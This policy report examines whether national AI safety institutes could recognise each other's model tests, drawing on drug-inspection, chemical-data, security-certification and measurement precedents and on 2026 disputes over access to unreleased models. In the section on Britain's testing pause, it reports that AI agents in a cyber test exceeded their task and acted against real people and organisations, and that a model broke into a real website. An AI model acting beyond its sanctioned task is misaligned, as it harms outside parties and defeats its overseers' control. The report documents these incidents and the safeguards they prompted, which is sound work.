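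The remaining objection is that an institute that stops running a test will lose the ability to run it, or even to notice when a partner has run it badly. *Safer together* warns that heavy reliance on partners in critical areas could prove damaging if political changes ended the cooperation. This became a practical concern in 2026. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give UK AISI new models before release, then reversed the decision in October, according to a Telegraph account cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A country that had relied on British results would have had no say in either decision.

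Partners can limit this risk by repeating a sample of each other's work. In the earlier example of model X, two institutes that recognised each other's results needed 8 team-weeks instead of 16. If each also repeated a quarter of its partner's four-week test, the total would rise to 10, still a saving of 6. The real total would be higher, because setting up a test takes much the same effort for a few tasks as for many. But staff maintain their skills by doing that set-up work, and they would learn more about a partner's reliability from running a sample themselves than from any written assurance.

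## What have recognition agreements achieved in other fields?

Regulators in several other fields already accept another country's tests and inspections. Their experience shows how long it took them to trust one another, how much work they saved and what went wrong.

### Inspections of medicine factories

American and European authorities both inspect the factories that supply their medicines, including factories abroad. In 1998 they signed an agreement to rely on each other's inspections, but they never fully implemented it, according to *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) from EMA, the EU's medicines agency. *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had not settled how to judge whether a European inspectorate was as good as its own.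 The FDA expected the transition and the first year of operation to cost about $10 million, including the cost of about 125 full-time staff. PharmTech's *EU-US Mutual Recognition Agreement GMP Inspections* attributes the incomplete implementation to disputes about commercial secrets and American doubts about some national inspectorates. Those doubts mattered more after ten more countries joined the EU in 2004.

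The two sides tried again in 2014. European inspectorates were already auditing one another, so the FDA sent experts to watch. The first audit they observed was of Sweden's inspectorate, by British and Norwegian auditors, according to RAPS (2017), a professional body for regulatory staff. The FDA went on to observe audits of all 28 national inspectorates, according to Abdoo (2019), *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*. It also signed a confidentiality commitment with each one and checked each inspectorate's rules on conflicts of interest. The FDA approved the last inspectorate in July 2019, five years after the second attempt began and 21 years after the first agreement. It assessed inspectorates for veterinary medicines separately and finished only in May 2026.

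Under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), to accept a partner's document means only "to rely on the factual findings" in it. Each authority still draws its own conclusions and decides what to do about the factory. It can refuse a report that has serious gaps if it gives its reasons, and it can suspend its recognition of an inspectorate. It can also always inspect a factory itself, although this should be an exception. The partners don't need identical procedures, as long as their reports contain enough information for the other side to apply its own rules.

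The agreement saves the FDA a growing number of inspections. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) reports that the FDA used European reports in place of about 100 of its own inspections in the 2019 financial year and almost 200 in 2023. The FDA carried out 1,065 drug inspections itself in 2023, so the European reports extended its coverage by nearly a fifth. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* lists 393 recognised inspections for 2025, nearly all of them in the EU. But FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*, which covers a narrower range of products, lists only 61 partner inspections for 2025, plus 69 that helped the agency assess factories named in pending applications.

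FDA's *Inspections of Establishments*, which covers 2024, allows a rough estimate of the money saved. The agency spent about $96 million of its general funding on inspecting 1,031 foreign drug and device factories, or about $93,000 each. At that rate, the 206 inspections it recognised that year would have cost about $19 million. The true saving could be lower, because FDA staff must still read the reports and might not have inspected all of those factories. It could also be higher, because the $96 million leaves out the fees that companies pay.

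The FDA still inspected 227 drug and device factories in the EU in 2025. The agreement doesn't cover devices, which explains some of these visits, but *More FDA Inspections again*, an article on a trade website, estimates that about three quarters of the agency's EU inspections in 2023 fell within the agreement's scope. GAO gives several reasons why the FDA may not use a European report, including that the Europeans inspected something else or that an informant gave the FDA a tip. Sunscreen is a drug in the United States but a cosmetic in Europe, so European medicine inspectors have no reason to check factories that make it. AI institutes would have the same problem with any risk that a partner doesn't test for, such as bias, which UK AISI doesn't test for.

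Recognition also didn't protect the FDA from a shortage of inspectors. Its inspections fell by 36%, or about 600, between 2019 and 2023, partly because experienced staff left faster than it could replace them. The extra European reports made up for about 100 of the lost inspections. The FDA can ask a European inspectorate to visit a factory on its behalf, but some requests go unfilled because the Europeans lack staff too. As European inspectors travelled less, the number of their reports the FDA could use from countries such as India and China fell from about 30 in 2021 to fewer than five in 2023.

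### Shared reviews of new medicines

Before a new medicine goes on sale, regulators review a long dossier on the medicine's quality and its results in laboratory, animal and clinical studies. Two groups of regulators share this work in different ways.

The Access Consortium divides the work of reviewing new medicines among its members. Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland formed the group in 2007 but did not try sharing reviews until 2018, according to *Industry Perceptions and Experiences with the Access Consortium*. Britain joined in 2020. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) describes the process. Usually only one agency reviews each of the three technical parts of the dossier. The others comment on its assessment, and together they send the company a single list of questions.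 Three agencies therefore carry out three detailed reviews in total instead of nine, though they also spend time checking one another's. Each country then makes its own decision. The members had approved 60 new medicines in this way by the end of 2023.

Medicines reached these countries much sooner through Access, but mainly because companies applied earlier. A company usually applies to the FDA first and to smaller countries later. Skerritt and colleagues report that Access shortened this delay by a median of 257 to 374 days in the four founding countries. The reviews themselves shortened less, by 5 days in Canada, 27 in Australia, 86 in Singapore and 102 in Switzerland. These figures compare different medicines, and companies choose which ones to submit, so Access may not have caused the whole difference. They also measure time to a decision rather than the hours reviewers saved, which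 an agency needs to know if it wants to free staff.

Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019 for cancer medicines, is closer to parallel testing. The FDA coordinates, and the regulators can discuss a medicine during review, but each partner does its own review and makes its own decision, according to *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries*. By September 2024 the FDA had approved 101 medicines or new uses through Orbis, and at least one partner had approved 88 of them. Orbis reviews were shorter than reviews of other cancer medicines by 77 days in Canada, 94 in Singapore and 120 in Switzerland, but longer by 2 days in Israel, 23 in Australia and 50 in Brazil.

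Orbis adds to the FDA's work because FDA staff have to coordinate the partner agencies' reviews. In the most common type of Orbis review, the company applies to the partner after the FDA has approved the medicine. The partner doesn't attend the FDA's review meetings and mostly receives information. Smaller agencies gain access to the FDA's large cancer staff, and Skerritt and colleagues think this gives those agencies the confidence to decide earlier. But the FDA's capacity to coordinate is limited. FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions* at one point ruled out adding more countries, although FDA's *Project Orbis* now lists Japan as a partner. If UK AISI coordinated reviews for the whole Network, it could become a bottleneck in the same way.

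### Safety data on chemicals

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has run a system for accepting chemical safety data since 1981. Members must accept a safety study from another member if the laboratory used one of the OECD's published test methods and followed its rules of good laboratory practice, which cover matters such as written plans, trained staff and the storage of raw data. A company that wants to sell a pesticide in 20 countries can therefore run each animal test only once.

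Members accept only the data, so the same rat study may lead one government to impose a ban and another to require a warning label.

In the 1970s American regulators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory, had faked many of its safety studies. The FDA responded with rules for laboratories, and the OECD adopted similar principles in 1981. In 1989 its members also agreed on how each government should inspect the laboratories in its country. Experts from other member countries now visit these national inspection programmes periodically, and a government that doubts a study can ask for an audit.

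*Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (National Academies, 2020) reports an OECD estimate that the system saves €309 million a year across all sectors, partly by using fewer animals. The OECD runs the system, but a large saving is plausible because a single long-term animal study can cost millions. AI institutes would save much less per test. Running a full set of cyber tasks costs only a few thousand dollars in computing, even with UK AISI's large token budgets. Most of the possible saving is in specialists' time, which an estimate in euros would not capture well.

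The system is also slow to adopt new test methods, because members have to agree on a method before they are obliged to accept its results, and this often takes years. The delay matters little for a standard skin irritation test, which will still be useful in a decade, but a set of hacking tasks may become too easy before members agree on it.

### Security certificates for software and devices

The closest precedent to AI testing is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Private laboratories examine each product at the vendor's expense, and a national body supervises the laboratories and issues the certificates. In 1998, five countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany) agreed to recognise one another's certificates. About 30 countries now belong to this agreement, the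 Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement.

The standard has seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A level describes how closely the evaluators examined the product, not how secure it is. At EAL1 they mostly check that the product works as its documents describe. At EAL2 the vendor also supplies information about the design, and evaluators look for weaknesses that an attacker with basic skills could exploit. At EAL4 they study the design in more detail and read some of the source code. At EAL7 the vendor must support its design with formal mathematical proofs.

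Members originally recognised certificates up to EAL4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to EAL2, because results at higher levels depended too much on who did the evaluation. Two laboratories can follow the same checklist and get the same answer, but a search for hidden weaknesses depends on the evaluators' skill, time and knowledge of attacks. Governments are also reluctant to share their best attack methods, or to trust a foreign laboratory with products that protect state secrets.

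The members kept one route to wider recognition. Experts from governments, laboratories and companies can write a joint set of requirements and tests for one type of product, such as network devices, and members then recognise certificates based on it, even if it includes checks from levels up to EAL4. A smaller group of European countries recognised higher levels for smart cards and similar devices, where their laboratories had years of shared experience. The EU has since replaced that arrangement with its own certification scheme.

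Elicitation in AI testing is comparable to a high assurance level in the Common Criteria, because a partner can't easily verify how hard the testers tried. Following the Common Criteria's example, AI institutes could start with a narrow agreement, such as one covering a single set of cyber tasks with a fixed token budget, and leave expert probing to each institute or a small group of close partners.

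A country that wants to issue certificates must first let experts from existing members watch it supervise real evaluations. Other members then reassess it about every five years. Countries can also join without issuing certificates and accept those of other members. Britain moved into this group in 2019, when it stopped issuing its own, so it no longer trains its staff by supervising evaluations under the standard.

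The arrangement saves a vendor from paying for a separate evaluation in each country, though there appears to be no official estimate of the total savings. Its main weakness is that evaluations are slow, often taking many months, and each certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. When the vendor fixes a security flaw, customers may have to choose between the certified version and the safer one. AI developers also update their models and safeguards frequently, so a certificate for a model could go out of date even faster.

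More evaluations don't always find more flaws. In 2024 NinjaLab, a French security company, found a weakness in the cryptographic software of chips made by Infineon. About 80 evaluations at the highest levels had missed it over 14 years. The evaluators had similar training and looked for similar attacks. AI institutes that share tasks and methods could also all miss the same flaws.

### Comparisons between measurement institutes

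National measurement institutes, such as NIST in the United States, maintain each country's standards for mass, length, voltage and other quantities. In 1999 the heads of institutes from 38 countries signed an arrangement to recognise one another's measurements and calibration certificates. It now includes institutes from about 100 countries.

National measurement institutes build trust by measuring the same thing. One institute sends an object, such as a metal weight, to each participant in turn. Each participant measures it without knowing the others' results and reports a value with its uncertainty. The coordinator calculates a reference value and publishes how far each institute's result was from it. An institute can't quietly withdraw a bad result once it has seen the others. Institutes also review one another's quality systems, and a public database lists what each one can measure and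 how precisely. If an institute no longer meets the requirements for a measurement, that measurement is removed from its listing.

This arrangement saves work because each institute measures the object once in a joint exercise. Checking every pair among ten institutes would take 45 comparisons. But even a joint comparison can take years, partly because the object has to travel and may change on the way. The workload grew so much that the members reviewed the arrangement in the mid-2010s and looked for ways to run fewer comparisons.

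AI institutes could run such comparisons faster, because they can copy an openly released model perfectly and all test it in the same week. The Network's 2024 pilot was in effect a small one. A regular version, with the normalised error published for each institute, would show which partners get reliable results. It would be most useful if the institutes submitted their results before seeing anyone else's, since in the pilot they helped one another correct their set-ups.

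### Conditions that recur

These schemes differ widely, but all depend on a fairly stable test or format, a common standard, checks by other members, and a way to stop relying on a partner.

| Scheme | Stable element | Common standard | Who checks the members | How a member can stop relying on a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-US factory inspections | Rules for manufacturing medicines | Comparable rules, without identical procedures | European auditors, with the FDA watching | Suspend an inspectorate or inspect the factory itself |
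| Access reviews | Format of the dossier | Shared scientific guidelines | The other agencies, which comment on each review | Reach a different decision |
| OECD chemical data | Published test methods | Good laboratory practice | Visiting experts from other members | Ask for an audit of the study |
| Common Criteria | Published criteria and assurance levels | The same criteria | Experts who watch real evaluations | Refuse a certificate on national security grounds |
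| Measurement | The object and the unit | Shared rules for stating uncertainty | All participants, through published comparisons | Stop accepting a measurement once the database no longer lists it |

Stability is the condition that AI tests most clearly fail, since cyber scores from 2024 were out of date within two years. The FDA took five years to assess its European partners, and an equally long assessment of a partner's hacking tasks would be obsolete well before it was finished.

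But the FDA assessed inspectorates, not individual inspections, and then relied on their reports about factories that neither side had seen before. AI institutes could likewise assess how a partner trains its staff, tunes prompts, looks for cheating and records its settings. These practices change more slowly than the tasks, but they do change, as token budgets have shown, so a check every five years would be too infrequent. A short yearly check on a new open model would be more suitable.

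The institutes only partly have a common standard. The Network's guidance of July 2026 covers automated tests of models but leaves out agents and safeguards. The EU-US agreement suggests that institutes can recognize each other's tests without first agreeing on every method, as long as each report contains enough detail for the partner to judge the result. Providing that detail is much easier than agreeing on every method, but some reports would still fall short. The FDA received one such report, three pages long and too short on detail to be useful, from a regulator with which it had no recognition agreement.

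Secrecy makes peer audit harder, though not impossible. Drug factories have trade secrets too, and the American and European authorities eventually agreed on stronger confidentiality terms so that they could exchange reports with fewer redactions. According to the National Academies, the FDA needed a new provision in US law for this. An AI institute could let two cleared specialists from a partner watch a biology test on its premises, without giving them copies of the tasks. The partner would learn a lot about the quality of the test, but the visit would take up the time of the specialists who are hardest to find. This arrangement would also suit two or three close allies better than all ten members of the Network.

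A right to suspend a partner is easy to write into an agreement but harder to use. If the FDA suspended a European inspectorate, it could send its own inspectors, because it has kept hundreds of them. An AI institute that had closed its biology team could not take over a suspended partner's biology tests. Suspension may also come too late. Regulators can recall a medicine if they learn that an inspection was poor. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded. Partners should therefore be more cautious about relying on each other's tests when a developer plans to release the weights.

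### Novel products under time pressure

The reviews of new medicines suggest that recognition can work for more than slow, familiar products. A new cancer drug is unfamiliar, its dossier is full of commercial secrets, and patients may die while regulators wait. Yet regulators in several countries review such drugs together. Tukysa was the first entirely new drug approved through Orbis. According to a company representative quoted in *Advancing accelerated regulatory review with Real-Time Oncology Review*, its maker applied to five regulators within 30 days. The FDA approved it four months later, and the others followed within another four. If regulators can do this for a new drug, AI institutes might be able to do it for a new model.

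This is a good argument for sharing information before a release, but a weaker one for dividing the work, because Orbis was fast even though each regulator still did its own review. The Access members do divide the work, but they found their method too slow for COVID-19 medicines and vaccines and shared information on those instead. Britain has a procedure for recognising foreign approvals within 60 days, but Skerritt and colleagues note that it excludes medicines whose active substance is the first of its kind. Regulators seem least willing to rely on others for the most novel products. Even in Orbis, only about a third of approvals were for new drugs, and most of the rest extended the use of existing ones.

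Drug reviewers also start with more evidence than AI testers do. The company has already run the clinical trials, often over several years, and sends every agency in the Access group the same technical dossier. The agencies mainly read and question this evidence, whereas AI institutes have to produce much of theirs themselves in the short time before a release.

An AI developer could narrow this gap by giving several institutes the same version of a model on the same day, along with its own test records in full. The institutes could then question the developer together, as drug regulators do, and divide the new tests among themselves. Access's members took 11 years to go from forming a group to sharing their first review, which suggests that the institutes would first have to agree in detail on who does what.

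## Who decides whether a foreign institute may test an unreleased model?

The developer decides who gets an unreleased model. Drug regulators who share a review all receive the same dossier, but AI institutes have no such guarantee, and an institute that is left out has nothing to test before the release. In 2026 the US government showed how much influence it has over the developer's decision.

### Access by agreement

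UK AISI depends on agreements with companies because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to make them share their models. According to UK AISI's review of 2025, the British government's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, all include commitments to work with the institute. UK AISI also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it announced work with Microsoft on testing dangerous abilities and safeguards. A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend but gives neither a right it could enforce in court.

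These arrangements can cover when an institute gets a model and which version it gets. Early access means testing before release. Privileged access means a version that customers can't buy, usually with some safeguards switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that, as a "trusted testing partner", the institute can disable the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. An institute can have one kind of access without the other. Once a model is on sale, any institute can test the customer version, but only with its safeguards on.

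The US centre's agreements with developers are voluntary too. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to reviews before release, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive called the new American tests a significant reversal for the Trump administration, which had dropped earlier security reviews as too burdensome. The White House began to reconsider after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software flaws. Officials considered mandatory reviews, but the framework they completed in August was voluntary. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access under the AI Act, though the Act mainly covers models that developers put on the European market.

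### What the developer's home government can do

A government can override these agreements by banning exports. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Trump administration banned exports of an earlier generation of Anthropic's Mythos model in the summer of 2026, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could get around the model's safeguards. The government later restored access. UK AISI was running Mythos 5 in late July, so the ban either did not apply to the institute or was not in force at the time.

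A government can also choose who receives a model. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, the companies had picked the recipients themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Daybreak. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The threat of another export ban would give a developer good reason to comply even if it were only asked.

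### September and October 2026

At the start of September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a set of US organisations only. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. UK AISI did not receive the model. Jones, citing the Financial Times, and Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, both reported that Anthropic had never before bypassed the institute when releasing a model. Because Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale, the institute could not simply test the customer version afterwards.

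The British Cabinet Office said only that UK AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. The institute's relations with OpenAI seemed normal, since it tested GPT-6 Astra the week OpenAI released the model.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official defended the request "because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so,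 the policy had not stopped UK AISI from testing GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, perhaps because American officials had already finished testing it.

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI, though neither company had replied to a request for confirmation. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model.

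On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that UK AISI would keep its early access and that Britain had worked closely with the US to secure this. According to the Telegraph, Narayan had lobbied for the change himself.

Some of this story relies on unnamed officials. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) notes that Politico's sources for the request were the senior official and another person familiar with the matter. Reuters' later report on the reversal, published in The Straits Times, relies on the Telegraph.

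| Claim | Who confirmed it | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic did not give UK AISI Mythos 5.1 before release | UK AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access | Whether Anthropic did this because the government asked; it declined to comment to Politico |
| The White House asked both companies to hold back new models | An unnamed British official, to Bloomberg | The White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg |
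| The aim was to secure American systems first | Nobody on the record; one unnamed US official said so | Whether there were other reasons |
| The US reversed the request | Narayan, on the record | Why the US changed its mind, and whether American tests still come first |

### What access Britain has had since

On 1 December, UK AISI published cyber tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff tested the models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate path for an attacker. The models' cyber safeguards were off, according to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts.

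UK AISI therefore still has privileged access to OpenAI's most capable models, but it is less certain that the institute has early access. The institute did not say in its summary whether it had tested either Astra model before release, and GPT-6 Astra had been out for almost three months when the results appeared.

There is even less evidence about Anthropic. UK AISI's list of publications, which runs to late October, includes no test of Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. The institute may have tested them without publishing anything, since it often advises companies and ministers in private. Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

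### Why unreleased models stay within a small circle

In September, the US treated Britain much as Thurnherr had advised both countries to treat the Network's other members. Her 2025 framework sorts information by whether it includes a developer's secrets and whether a leak could help others build more capable AI or threaten national security.

| Group | Answers to the two questions | Examples | Who should receive it |
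|---|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | No to both | Testing standards, testing software, lessons about running an institute | The whole Network |
| "Gray Area" | At least one unclear, neither a clear yes | Test results shared after release, detailed test methods, forecasts of future abilities | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Yes to at least one | Access to unreleased models, test results before release, model weights | Not the Network for now, but perhaps trusted allies |

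Unreleased models fall into the most restricted group because a leak could show competitors what a new product can do before it goes on sale, or help a rival state catch up. Thurnherr adds that developers might stop cooperating with an institute that shared their models too widely.

The framework would allow some pooling between pairs of allies, in practice probably the US, Britain and perhaps one other country. Even Britain's agreement with Australia, a close ally, is more modest. When the two institutes announced it in May 2026, they promised to work together on best practices and share research findings, but did not mention model access.

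Other members could still build tasks in advance, since this doesn't require access to the model, but they could not score the model's answers, because those are pre-release test results. On release day, the results move from "High Trust" to the "Gray Area" and more members can help, but too late to influence the release.

Thurnherr assumed that Britain and the US were both insiders, since both are home to leading developers, but she warned that their institutes might lose their advantage in information. The British institute came close to losing it in 2026, because Britain has little control over models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the US alone decides who may test those models, it could become the only insider.

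### The security case for and against a hold

A model that is good at hacking can find flaws in government systems. If American officials learn about those flaws first, they can fix them before anyone else sees what the model can do. Extra testers also raise the risk of a leak. If each institute had a 1% chance of leaking something important about an unreleased model (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be about 2% with two institutes and nearly 10% with ten.

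UK AISI's own incident in July, described below, adds to this argument because it showed that a model with its safeguards off can cause trouble even when experienced testers are using it. But the official did not mention the incident in the reported explanation. UK AISI also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar problems, so the models were not obviously safer with their developers.

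The main argument against a hold is that other countries need time to prepare too. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and attackers anywhere can use a model once it is public. A hold also deprives the US of help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and the UK government says the institute's findings feed into its work with national security partners and foreign counterparts.

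The official's reason also applies much better to cyber tests than to biological ones. An agency that learns about a software flaw can repair it, but there is no equivalent repair for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. The usual remedy is better safeguards in the model itself, which British testers can help improve for everyone.

A short head start for American cyber testers therefore seems reasonable, as long as it has a fixed limit. If a developer allowed four weeks for testing and the US took the first week alone, UK AISI would still have three. The request Politico reported had no such limit. If American officials used the full month their voluntary reviews can take, UK AISI would receive the model on the day it came out.

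### Could a partner have covered Britain's testing pause?

Even an institute with full access may be unable to use it. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI discovered that AI agents had gone beyond their task in 10 of 122 attempts at a routine cyber test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

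UK AISI reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It promised that before resuming them it would control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they ran and reconsider how it designed them. By 1 October, it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. Several of its teams had worked on the changes with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which took staff time that could have gone into other reviews.

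GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all came out while UK AISI's riskiest cyber tests were paused, so it could not have run those tests on them before release even if it had received every model. The American hold probably prevented less cyber testing than the headlines suggested. It may have harmed UK AISI's work on biology and safeguards more, because the pause did not cover that work.

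A partner stepping in would have needed access to the same unreleased models with their safeguards off, suitable tasks, and available cyber specialists. The American centre came closest, since it had its own agreements with developers and had tested Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI in July. But Britain would have benefited only if the US had shared the results before release, and by September the White House was restricting what Britain could see.

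Other members would have had more trouble getting access. Australia and the EU's AI Office had run hacking tests in the Network's 2025 exercise, but only on openly released models. Developers would have had to agree within a few weeks to give these members unreleased models without safeguards.

A private company, Irregular, covered part of the gap. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in one set of tests, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set, which simulated attacks from start to finish, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. These results would have shown British officials that the new model was much better at hacking, but could not replace tests on UK AISI's own simulated networks, which let the institute compare a new model with those it had tested before.

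However, Irregular also had an incident. According to OpenAI, someone had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet, and a model broke into a real website. Irregular paused those evaluations too. UK AISI wrote that open internet access and disabled filters had been common practice in such tests, so other testers could easily have had the same weakness. A careful partner would have checked its own set-up before taking on British work, and that would have delayed its help.

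A partner institute could take over quickly only if the developer had already approved it as a substitute and it had copies of the tasks and some practice in running them. The partner should also use a test environment built by a different team, so that one mistake would not stop both institutes. The American centre is the obvious substitute for UK AISI, but Britain could not have counted on it in September 2026.

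## How many qualified testers do the institutes have, and in which skills?

An institute that takes over a partner's tests needs qualified people as well as access to the models. The two institutes with the most experience with unreleased models differ greatly in size. UK AISI has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a lower total of roughly 100 employees. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

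The table covers all ten members. "Unknown" does not mean a government keeps the figure secret. The last column is based mostly on the joint exercises and each institute's publications.

| Member | Staff | Yearly budget | Computing | Best-documented work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Over 100 technical staff (2026) | £66m, about $88m (2026) | Priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5bn | Cyber, biology, safeguards, model behaviour |
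| United States | Unknown; 93 posts for all of NIST's AI work (fiscal 2026) | $10m, plus part of a loan (fiscal 2026) | Unknown | Cyber, biology and chemistry, Chinese models |
| France | Unknown; combines four state bodies (2025) | Unknown | Unknown | Measurement, hacking tasks, French |
| Singapore | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Testing software, AI agents, several languages |
| Japan | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Safeguards in other languages |
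| Australia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Hacking tests, repeat runs |
| EU AI Office | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Regulation, hacking tests |
| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | AI agents, Korean |
| Canada | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Cantonese and Farsi, reporting standards |
| Kenya | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Kiswahili, fraud tasks |

### How concentrated are the testers?

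The American centre probably has between 20 and 40 staff, not counting experts on loan from other agencies. This range is based on two rough estimates. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 posts for all the agency's AI work, and the centre accounts for about a fifth of that work's budget, so a proportional share would be about 18 posts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the centre's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, including part of the loan, and assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, the funding would pay for at most 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

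Britain spends between 85% and 90% of the two institutes' combined budget. Its share of the whole Network's testers is much less certain. If the American centre had 30 testers and the other eight members had 15 each (both invented figures), Britain would have about 40% of the total. If those eight had 30 each, its share would fall to 27%. Britain very probably has the largest group either way, but these figures don't show whether two or three institutes employ most of the Network's testers.

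Even UK AISI may have only a few people for any one subject. It lists seven research areas as examples, from cyber misuse to human influence, and also has people working on biology and engineering. If it divided 100 technical staff equally among these nine areas, each would have about 11.

### Which skills are scarce?

Testing a model takes several kinds of expertise. The last column of the next table is an estimate based on how sensitive each subject is.

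| Skill | What these staff do | Members with documented strength | Need for security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineering | Build and run the software for tests | UK, US, Singapore | Low, except on secure systems |
| Cyber offence | Design attack tasks and judge whether an attack is real | UK, US, France; Australia and the EU have run hacking tests | High for secret attack methods |
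| Biology and chemistry | Judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon | UK, US | High for work on weapons |
| Model behaviour | Find out whether a model deceives, cheats or exceeds its instructions | UK, US | Low, except with secret material |
| Language and culture | Translate tasks and judge answers as a local speaker would | Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea | Low |
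| Statistics | Plan how many attempts to run and measure the uncertainty | UK, US, France | Low |

Fewer Network members have a public record in biology and chemistry than in any other subject. That may partly reflect secrecy, since the Network has never tested these subjects jointly. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy website, notes that only government bodies authorised to handle sensitive information may carry out some national security tests. A biologist without clearance could write harmless practice tasks, but could not check them against classified knowledge of weapons.

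The American centre has its own chemistry and biology team, but IFP expects it to develop the most sensitive tests with other departments, such as Homeland Security and Energy. NIST's request to Congress for 34 new posts at the centre in fiscal 2027 suggests the same. The posts include five AI evaluation scientists and two senior cyber offence specialists. None has biology or chemistry in its title, though the two "physical scientists" might be chemists.

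NIST's request would add $16 million to a base of $11 million, but the number of testers would not grow in proportion, because only $3.7 million of the increase is for salaries. Much of the rest is for research contracts, outside services, benefits and equipment. NIST also assumed that hiring delays would leave it with the equivalent of only 25 full-time staff in the first year. It planned to publish eight reports on advanced models in 2027 with the increase, or four without it.

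By June 2026 the planned total had risen from $27 million to $28 million, but Congress had not yet approved it (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). IFP calculated that the centre would need $26 million for a minimal version of its work and $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. By that estimate, the request would pay for little more than the minimum. In January, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had agreed that the centre could "benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

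### Do the institutes draw on the same people?

Institutes compete for staff with the companies whose models they test. UK AISI pays staff other than senior leaders up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). The New York Times reports that many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages, and that some called their work a government "tour of duty". The phrase suggests that they don't plan to spend their careers there, so the institute will have to keep replacing them.

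The ordinary civil service pay scale in Washington reaches $195,200 in 2025, according to IFP, almost exactly the British maximum. NIST budgeted only $144,000 or $169,000 for each of the new scientists and engineers, and IFP thinks the centre would have to use special pay rules to attract senior researchers. Neither institute can therefore outbid the other by much, and both rely on the small group of experts who can afford to earn far less than a developer would pay them.

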